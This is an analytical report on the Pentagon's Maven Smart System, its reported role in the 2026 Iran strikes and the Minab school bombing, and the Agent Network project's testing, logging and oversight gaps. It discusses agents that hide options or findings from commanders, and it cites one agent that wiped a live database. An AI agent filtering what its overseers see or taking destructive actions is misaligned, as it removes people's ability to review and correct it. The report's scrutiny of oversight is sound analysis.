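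CSET, the Georgetown University center where Probasco works, makes a similar case for using such software in ammunition resupply and in planning daily air missions. It concludes that these processes could become faster "while maintaining quality and human judgement", and that new risks would need attention. These studies examine what the software could do, so they don't show how MSS performs now.

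Forecast International is more pessimistic, warning that rapid deployment could outpace the military's ability to validate its data. Manson takes a position between the two. MSS tags every piece of data, so investigators could in principle trace a decision more easily than before. But outsiders can't judge whether the vetting is adequate without knowing how long each decision takes and how many sources the staff use to corroborate a target, and the military has not released this information. CSIS's statement is therefore best read as describing what a careful staff could achieve with MSS, as the published evidence doesn't show how many staffs achieve it.

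### A permanent program under CDAO

From 2022, CDAO and NGA shared responsibility for Maven. CDAO paid for MSS licenses and managed the system's text functions, while NGA handled imagery and produced image-recognition models. In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered CDAO to assume oversight of MSS within 30 days and told officials to make it a program of record by the end of September.

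NGA has had its own program of record, called Maven, since 2023. Manson told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for it. If so, one office may be responsible for a wrong label and another for the map and LLM tools that pass the label on. Feinberg promised "clear lines of accountability" and rigorous testing standards, which would help, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published those standards or confirmed that MSS met the September deadline. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists MSS among its technology programs, which shows who manages it but not its budget status.

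Program-of-record status should at least improve training. Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS had lacked formal training because it was not a program of record, and that the designation was a signal to the services to organize it. They have many people to train, since the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

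The Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands, including the reserves, under an October 1 license agreement. It had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Terrill reports that the service is encouraging commands to choose someone to lead the work and that training materials are available, but that the service will publish its implementation plan separately. Marines got access before the plan, which would be a natural place to state who must check a label or an LLM's answer and what they need to see before accepting it.

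## Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System (MSS). They also hit an elementary school, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Unnamed officials describing the Pentagon's inquiry at first blamed old intelligence that nobody had double-checked. In later accounts, unnamed officials also said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The Pentagon has not released its report.

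### What officials have confirmed

Officials have said little on the record about AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), said on March 11 that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and that people made the final decisions. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

Vision of Humanity attributes the figure of 1,000 targets on the opening day to CENTCOM. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites an April 8 White House tally of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

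Most of what is known about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources. According to an excerpt in OODA Loop, the Washington Post reported on March 4, citing three of them, that Maven was helping to provide real-time targeting and target prioritization. A week later, the Post added that Maven had suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning for the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran that story, as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

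As other outlets repeated the claim, they came to report the number of targets US forces struck as the number an AI model helped choose. The Decoder first summarized the Post as reporting that the system suggested hundreds of targets and that the military struck roughly 1,000. Its later article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said that Maven with Claude had suggested all 1,000. NOTUS wrote that Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks.

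### The first 1,000 targets

CENTCOM had probably prepared most of the first day's targets before the war, though it does not appear to have published the number. A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) referred to "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes.

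Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that the older prepared targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

The pace after the first day also suggests that the campaign opened with a prepared list. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. The White House total averages about 340 a day over the 38 days. Staffs may have needed more time once they had to find new targets, though a shortage of missiles or aircraft could also have slowed the campaign.

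CSIS calls the first day's count "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". That implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day, but CSIS does not identify the war, year or force behind that limit. A fair comparison would need similar numbers of aircraft and missiles and similar preparation time, because a command with too few weapons cannot strike 1,000 targets however good its software is. Without that information, the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from Maven, let alone from its language model.

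### What Claude did in Iran and Venezuela

Forecast International argues that commentators were wrong to treat Claude as the main driver of target selection. It cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who describes Claude as coordinating other parts of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarizes documents.

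Two of the Post's sources described a larger role for Claude, saying that its pairing with Maven was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. But the Post said that Maven, which includes several other kinds of software, suggested and ranked the targets, so its report is consistent with the argument that Claude did not play the main role.

On this evidence, Claude probably did not pick the targets, but its summaries and points of interest could have influenced which ones officers considered.

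The Decoder cites a Guardian report that Maven also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. This function could matter more for human review. It is unclear whether an LLM does the evaluation, and whether a military lawyer sees the result before or after forming an opinion.

Even Anthropic's lawyers relied on press reports when they argued in court that the Pentagon had used Claude in the attack. The company may have had better information that it could not disclose, but a supplier doesn't necessarily see what happens on a classified network. By July, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) was citing reports that SpaceX's Grok was also part of MSS and that US forces had used it in operations.

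There is less evidence about Claude's use in Venezuela, where US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 (CSIS puts the operation in February). Forecast International mentions a series of reports that Claude was used before and during the mission. CSIS says the Pentagon used it through an unspecified Palantir system, while Opinio Juris names MSS. None of the three sources describes what Claude was asked to do or who checked its answers.

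### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, in southern Iran, on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The school's site had once been part of the navy's base. A fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times, and the school later had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. It also had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils, according to a Reuters investigation that The Business Standard ran as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

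The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But a father who had come to collect his two sons, both of whom died, told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. A teacher was still phoning other parents. Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, and Reuters counted at least six other buildings hit in the military compound next door.

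The death toll is uncertain. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Iranian officials initially reported at least 175 deaths, and state media have reported 182 (168 children and 14 adults), according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 11 The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, which labeled the school a military target.

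The Post's sources disagreed about what planners thought the building was. One said it was on the approved list as a factory. Another said an arms depot was among the targets in the area, but did not know whether the military had confused the two. The difference matters for finding the mistake, because a wrong label and a wrong location require different checks.

### Which check could have caught it

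An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The DIA had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so the entry may have been a low priority.

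Each target has an agency that must keep its information current. For the school, that was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Post. According to Kaine, the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

A separate civilian-harm team might have looked for civilians at the Minab site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon program, begun in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's findings that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

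These accounts allow a rough reconstruction along the targeting cycle:

| Check | What reportedly happened | Could it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Database upkeep | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Yes, if someone had copied it across |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Optional under current doctrine; unclear whether CENTCOM asked for it | Yes, with recent imagery |
| Civilian-harm review | None for this site | Probably, since its purpose was to find civilians |
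| Legal review and approval | Normal for any target; nobody has publicly identified who approved this one | Probably not, if the file showed only a military building |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Normal practice; unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of images | Yes, if reviewers compared old and new images |
| Launch | The missile flew to the coordinates it had been given | Very unlikely |

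Checks that brought in new information were the most likely to work. Careful officers reading the same old entry could all reach the same wrong conclusion, which is probably why repeated validation did not catch the error about the school.

Vetting seems to have been the best chance to catch the error. The New York Times reported that intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The officers also had time to check the target, because the building had been in the same place for years.

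Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Checking a single fixed building against public satellite images was clearly feasible. Checking every target on a very long list after a late order to attack would have been harder, but commanders chose how many targets to strike on the first day.

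Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Egypt Independent, citing the same CNN investigation, reported that commanders bypassed the warnings for expediency. If these reports are accurate, the failure was partly one of authority, because the software let people continue without re-verifying the intelligence.

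### What investigators concluded about AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably human error and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. The 1999 US airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a precedent. The CIA had used outdated maps to identify the target, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

Albergotti's sources also said that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. That is a good argument for using software to check target lists, but it doesn't establish what the software at CENTCOM was doing in February.

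Bloomberg's September investigation cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI among several causes, including old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's openly partisan newsletter, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this. But *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI alongside the intelligence failures.

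Bloomberg reported that Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab.

The March and September accounts can both be right. Nothing published so far shows that an AI model misidentified the school or that Claude summarized its file, but people may have checked less because they thought Maven was checking for them. This would be a form of automation bias in which staff trust the absence of an alert, and it is hard to notice because there is no output to question.

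Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, because in one the software failed to warn and in the other people ignored its warnings. The accounts may describe different systems, or a general warning about old data that appeared on so many targets that staff stopped reading it. A better alert would help if the software failed to warn, but if staff were ignoring warnings, they might dismiss that one too.

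Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike it added a function to Maven to re-review intelligence and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The function could well catch the error if another school were listed as a target. Staff would also have more reason to expect a warning, so CENTCOM would need to know how often the function fails to give one.

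### The unreleased report

*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the formal investigation began in March, after the preliminary assessment. The investigation's findings reached CENTCOM in April, according to CNN's sources. An official attributed the subsequent delay to the need to examine failures going back years, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for a review.

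On May 19 Cooper told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

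Senator Kaine asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. Neither inquiry appears to have received a public answer. Because Maven tags its data, investigators may be able to see who validated the school as a target and when, though probably not how carefully that person checked.

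### What a strike count can show

The figure of 1,000 targets shows that CENTCOM could plan, approve and carry out strikes on a very large scale, but not how carefully anyone reviewed them. Some targets may have had months of work behind them and others only minutes.

Suppose a command has a list of 1,000 targets and 20 entries are out of date. A careful staff finds 18 of them and strikes the remaining 982 targets. A careless staff finds only two and strikes 998. Both could report hitting about 1,000 targets, but the careful staff has made two mistakes and the careless staff has made 18.

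*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to advocates who claim it did. But a rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven made targeting worse, because the number of strikes, the places they hit and the rules for approving them can all change at the same time.

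The number of targets reviewers removed from the list in the last week before the war would be more informative, as would the age of the newest image for each target that stayed on it. CENTCOM could publish both in aggregate without naming any sites.

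## Agent Network, and the testing and tracking of agents

Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, but no warning came for the school in Minab. Commanders are likely to depend on software alerts much more with Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on June 25, 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and bring options to a commander without being asked. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing, but it does not appear to have published a test plan or any results, and the offices that would do much of the checking are short of staff.

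### What the Pentagon launched

CDAO leads the project with Pacific Command, European Command and Southern Command. The January strategy gave each pace-setting project six months to hold a first demonstration with users, and the launch came two weeks before that deadline.

Palantir supplies the command-and-control software that also underlies Maven. Lumbra supplies orchestration software, which hands tasks to different agents and combines their results. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the aim is to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, so officers will probably see the agents' options on a map they already use.

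Perez reported for MeriTalk that Agent Network's first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials have not publicly defined predictive targeting, but it presumably means forecasting where a target will be or which sites an enemy will use next. An analyst can check a label on an image against the image itself, but has nothing yet to compare a forecast with.

Agent Network is one of several agent projects at these headquarters. Pacific Command and European Command have been testing Thunderforge, and Stanley told Congress in May that CDAO and European Command were developing a separate "Agentic Warfighting" initiative. It is unclear whether the three projects share agents, data or test results.

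### From answering questions to raising them

An officer who uses a chatbot decides what to ask. The question often reflects a doubt, such as whether a port is really open, and the officer reads the answer with that doubt in mind. With agents that scan continuously, the officer may not have thought about the subject before the options appear. The launch notice mentions only the scanning, the options and the commander's decision, but a system of this kind would have to work roughly like this:

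1. Someone decides what the agents should watch for and how important a finding must be before they raise it.
2. The agents read new reports and check them against other data.
3. They pass over most of what they read and raise a few findings.
4. They turn each finding into options and rank them.
5. **A commander or staff officer reads the options. This is the first point at which the public accounts have a person reviewing the agents' work.**
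6. The commander chooses an option, asks for others or does nothing.

There is a good case for using agents this way, because no staff can read everything that arrives and an agent can compare two databases at any hour. At Minab, an agent with access to both the target database and the analyst's 2019 note might have flagged the mismatch between them years before the strike.

Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, but a commander can ask an intelligence officer what the morning briefing left out, and the officer may remember. With Agent Network, it is possible that no person has read the reports the agents passed over.

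### Three options and a missing fourth

Suppose the agents find a truck in a town, and an image-recognition model has labeled the truck a missile launcher. The agents draft four options and score each by its percentage chance of destroying the truck, minus five points for every hour of delay. The commander's screen shows the three highest-scoring options.

| Option | Chance of destroying the truck | Delay | Score | Shown? |
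|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Strike with an aircraft already in the air | 80% | 1 hour | 75 | Yes |
| B. Fire a missile from a ship | 75% | 2 hours | 65 | Yes |
| C. Wait until the truck leaves the town, then strike | 85% | 5 hours | 60 | Yes |
| D. Send a drone for a closer look, then strike if it is a launcher | 95% | 8 hours | 55 | No |

The commander asks a lawyer about the risk to the town, takes ten minutes to decide and picks C. The commander has chosen carefully among the three options, but all three depend on the label being right. If one in five such labels is wrong, there is a 20 percent chance that the truck is something else, whichever of the three is chosen. Only option D would reveal the error, and the score doesn't include that benefit.

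If the designers had deducted three points an hour instead of five, the scores would be 77 for A, 69 for B, 70 for C and 71 for D. Option D would then rank second, and B would drop off the list. A deduction of five points an hour may be reasonable for a launcher about to fire but far too large for one that has sat in the same yard for a week. An engineer may have chosen the number months earlier without considering either case.

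A ranked list that arrives within seconds encourages people to choose from it, though an experienced commander might still ask for a closer look. It would take almost no effort to add a line at the bottom of the screen stating that the software had hidden one option because of its eight-hour delay. Commanders could also approve the scoring rule themselves, since it partly determines what they decide.

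Findings that the agents never raise are harder to catch. An analyst can look for them by reading a random sample of the reports the agents passed over. If 2 percent of those reports should have reached the commander, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one, and a week's sample of 250 has a 99 percent chance. If the rate is one in 1,000, the weekly sample has only a 22 percent chance. Sampling can therefore expose an agent that often fails to raise important reports, but it will usually miss a rare failure, even a serious one.

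### What must be tested, and by whom

The Department of War promised in its launch notice that Agent Network would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The notice does not specify which tests the agents must pass, who sets the standard or who could block the launch of an agent that fails. Directive 3000.09's testing rules probably do not cover these agents.

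The strategy is more specific about speed. The Department of War ordered CDAO to report each month on how quickly the projects deploy and how much they shorten operations. CDAO must also measure use and "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. Mission impact could include errors, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to count them. Project leaders therefore have more reason to get agents into use than to look for their mistakes.

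Testing a scanning agent takes more work than testing a chatbot with questions that have known answers, because testers also need to measure what the agent misses. For example, they can plant known events in a stream of old reports and count how many reach the commander's screen.

Test results can go out of date quickly, because the strategy's 30-day rule brings in new models that may overlook different reports. Commands also change the software's workflows after they receive it. At a conference in September, Stanley said Maven's operational users take the process and "reconstruct it" to improve it, Harper reported. These changes probably make the tool more useful, but a test of the version CDAO delivered may not cover the version a command uses. Repeating the tests also takes secure computing power, which the Pentagon is short of.

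CDAO has its own test team, which Malpass praised. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* cites that praise as evidence of safeguards, but Malpass was speaking in April, two months before the launch, and not about Agent Network in particular.

The team also works for CDAO, the office that leads Agent Network. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that CDAO moved under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The under secretary also sets up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules, and receives the monthly reports on the projects' progress. The people who build the agents, those who test them and those who can waive the tests therefore all answer to one official. This can get faults fixed quickly, but it makes checks by people who don't answer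 to that official more important.

### The operational test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the obvious outside check. Congress created it in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions, after failures that included rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, arguing that it did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The order reduced the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

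The office's list of programs to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some programs left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had canceled them. The number of programs per civilian post still rose, from about 2.1 to 3.8. That comparison is rough, since not every post involves assessing programs and contractors used to do part of the work. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

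Nobody appears to have published a count of AI tests that the office dropped or weakened, so the effect on AI is partly a matter of inference. Three findings suggest that it was harmful:

- Defense News reported that the cuts eliminated the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which by its title would have been a natural home for work on AI.
- By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast acquisition route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid testing.
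- The reorganization restricted the staff's access to secure rooms and made classified oversight harder, according to a letter from lawmakers that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. Agent Network scans defense intelligence, so much of any serious test would be classified.

By January 2026, the office's cyber assessment group again had nine of its ten posts filled. The group could be useful if an enemy planted false reports for the agents to find.

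Agent Network may never have been on the office's oversight list. The office mainly oversees weapon programs, and the Pentagon classes the agents as decision support. The "operational evaluation" in the launch notice could mean a review by this office or a trial during a command's exercise. A trial run by the project's own sponsors would be much weaker evidence than a review by the office.

The public might not see the results even if the office tested the agents. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The Pentagon had also failed by May to deliver a report Congress required on the effects of the cuts. GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a case of this happening.

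### Counting the agents

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a defense intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of the agents will be nearly impossible. The official was nonetheless enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents.

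The available counts support the official. CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 reported AI use cases in February 2026. The Pentagon opened Agent Designer weeks later. In May, Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed "over 60,000" agents, well below the count another official had given in April. Stanley may have been counting only agents in use, but an outsider can't tell. A single use case can cover thousands of agents, so even a complete list would not show who owns a particular agent or what data it can read.

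Most federal agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in earlier work on generative AI. CDAO (2024) said the Pentagon was keeping a similar internal inventory. An internal inventory could be enough for commanders and test teams if it is current.

Agents should be easier to track on Agent Network than on GenAI.mil. A common network could give CDAO one place to register them, which is harder to do when each unit builds its own tools. The agents that present options to a theater commander may also number in the dozens rather than the thousands, though the Pentagon has not released a figure. CDAO could require a named owner, a list of permitted data sources and a recent test for each of these agents, without requiring the same for every agent that formats meeting notes.

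The Pentagon has few people to write and apply such requirements. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized posts for responsible AI by February. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the October GAO report. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage.

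GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the Pentagon, and a project's requirements can be sound even if they are worded differently from the tenets. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because an agent that passes its first test can still fail later. GAO examined some uses of agentic AI, but it is unclear which answers concerned them.

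In July 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General began checking the status of its open recommendations on AI, including some from a November 2024 evaluation of how CDAO governs and buys AI.

### What an agent cannot compute

Defense One also reported a warning about the limits of agents from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He bases it on the time-hierarchy theorem from computer science, which shows, roughly, that no program can solve some problems within a given amount of computing time. An LLM performs about the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), whether the task is easy or hard. Sikka concludes that an LLM will inevitably hallucinate when a task needs more computation than its tokens provide.

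A tanker can visit 20 ships in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. If an officer asks for the best one, a model that answers in a few hundred tokens cannot compare them all and may produce a route that only looks sensible. But an agent can pass the problem to routing software, which can find a very good route without comparing every one. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to give agents proper tools and check that they used them, but a weaker reason to expect agents to fail at staff work in general, much of which is reading and comparing documents.

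Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, thinks people underestimate agents and says they can do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. But he also cites a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warns of a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Scale AI, which sells agents to the military, calls AI "unreliable without humans" and says workforce training lags behind.

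### Off switches, logs and owners

Neither the Pentagon's 2020 principles nor NSPM-11 identifies who may switch off an agent that misbehaves. On a network that three commands share, European Command might want to suspend an agent that Pacific Command is relying on in a crisis. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a rule for settling such a dispute.

Switching an agent off also doesn't correct the work it has already done. Suppose an agent wrongly reports for six days that a port is open, and staff use its reports in 40 plans and briefings before an officer suspends it. A log of which documents used the reports would let the staff correct those 40 instead of rechecking everything they wrote that week.

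A useful log would also record the findings the agents passed over, the options they dropped and the scores behind each ranking. In the truck example, an investigator could then find out that option D existed and why the commander never saw it. Maven's existing data tags may provide part of this record, but the launch notice does not mention logs.

The strategy promised a single accountable leader for each project, but ownership has become less clear since the launch. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Pentagon declined to confirm who was directing Maven, the program Agent Network builds on. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director appointed over the summer had left and that several other senior roles were empty.

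By then the Pentagon had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. Stanley, who still runs the office, said its programs would continue uninterrupted. Its redesigned website now lists only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. The Pentagon could state which post has the authority to suspend an agent and how quickly the officer in that post must respond, even though security may be a reason to withhold some names.

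## Smaller staffs and the time left for review

Assigning an officer to check an agent's work does little good if the officer has no time to check it. The best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing is that, in exercises, about 20 people using it matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. The study behind the claim does not define what they matched, and the two head counts probably cover different kinds of staff. If 20 people had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, they would have 14.4 minutes per target. In an experiment, West Point cadets resisted a machine's wrong advice better than civilians did, but the cadets had to reach their own answers before seeing the advice, which Maven's users may not do.

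### Twenty people against two thousand

In the 2024 CSET study of the 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco writes that the corps could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The corps developed the Maven Smart System (MSS) largely through Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that began as a tabletop game in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of War.

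The passage has no footnote and does not define performance, which could mean the time from detection to strike, the number of targets in a day, or accuracy. Accuracy was probably not the main measure, because Probasco refers elsewhere to efficiency, and General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as the corps' commander, judged it by the efficiency of targeting.

Probasco's research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over eight months, watched a development exercise in June 2023, and received data from MSS under an agreement with the corps, so the comparison may be based on real measurements. But the corps was supplying the evidence of its own success, and the study leaves out operational details because the system is in use.

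The head counts are a bigger problem because they compare the people in one cell with the staff who supported the other. The corps' 20 also had outside help. At least 21 companies worked on MSS, some of their engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, and one contractor tested the software continuously.

The size of the reduction can depend heavily on who is counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2003 cell had 50 people in the room and 1,950 elsewhere, and the corps had 20 in the room and 300 elsewhere. Counting only the people in the rooms, the staff shrank from 50 to 20, or 2.5-fold. Counting everyone, it shrank from 2,000 to 320, or about sixfold. The reduction is a hundredfold only if everyone in the first group is compared with just the people in the room in the second. The real figures could favor Maven more than these do, especially since developers' work serves many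 units at once.

The claim also grew as it spread. Army Times reported in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* that the 2003 cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers. A blurb on a CSET page, *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), changed this to "two thousand fewer servicemembers". By 2026 CSIS was calling the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity gains.

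The largest change is in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of automation bias by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), which credits MSS with reducing the time needed to target accurately "by a factor of 100". The paper cites Probasco, whose study does not contain that figure. The factor of 100 may instead be the ratio of staff sizes, 2,000 to 20.

### What an exercise leaves out

Scarlet Dragon is a fairly realistic exercise. Soldiers start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. They also practice filtering out targets that would be unlawful to strike. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that in one iteration, software found training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, and a B-52 dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty.

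But a practice range has few schools or clinics for reviewers to find, and nobody dies if they miss one. It also can't reproduce the years of outdated database entries that a staff inherits in a real campaign.

Exercises are also short. The spring 2026 iteration lasted a week, although soldiers had to plan for more than 14 days of combat (Breaking Defense, 2026). A cell of 20 that reviews targets well for a week may do worse by the fifth week of a war, when some of its members are ill, exhausted or needed elsewhere. A larger staff can replace them more easily.

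### Minutes per target

The table shows the staff's working time per target, assuming everyone works a 12-hour shift and does nothing but review. It covers a day with 1,000 targets, the figure for the first day of strikes on Iran, and a day with 340, roughly the daily average over the first 38 days.

| Staff | Staff-hours a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 340 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
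| Two reviewers on duty at all times | 48 | 2.9 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 20 people | 240 | 14.4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 2,000 people | 24,000 | 24 hours | 71 hours |

The table combines target numbers from Iran with staff numbers from exercises (20 people) and from a war 23 years earlier (2,000 people). None of these accounts gives the number of people reviewing targets at CENTCOM in February 2026, so the table can't show how long anyone there spent on a target.

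The 20 people in a targeting cell would also have to find targets, match weapons to them, send orders and assess damage, so the row for two reviewers may be closer to what the cell could spare. If both reviewers had to look at every target, each would have less than a minute and a half for each target.

Vetting targets before a war leaves much more time to review the rest. If a command had properly vetted 900 of its 1,000 targets in the preceding months, 20 people could spend 144 minutes on each of the remaining 100. CENTCOM had probably prepared most of its opening targets, so the table may greatly understate the time available per target that day. But earlier vetting saves time only if it is still valid, and the entry for the school in Minab was years out of date.

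A sensible staff would also spend more time on hard targets than on easy ones. Two reviewers on duty all day have 2,880 minutes between them. If they spend one minute on each of 900 easy targets, they have almost 20 minutes for each of 100 hard ones. Someone, or some software, must first decide which targets are easy. The school would probably have been classed as easy, because it was a fixed building that the database had listed as a military site for years.

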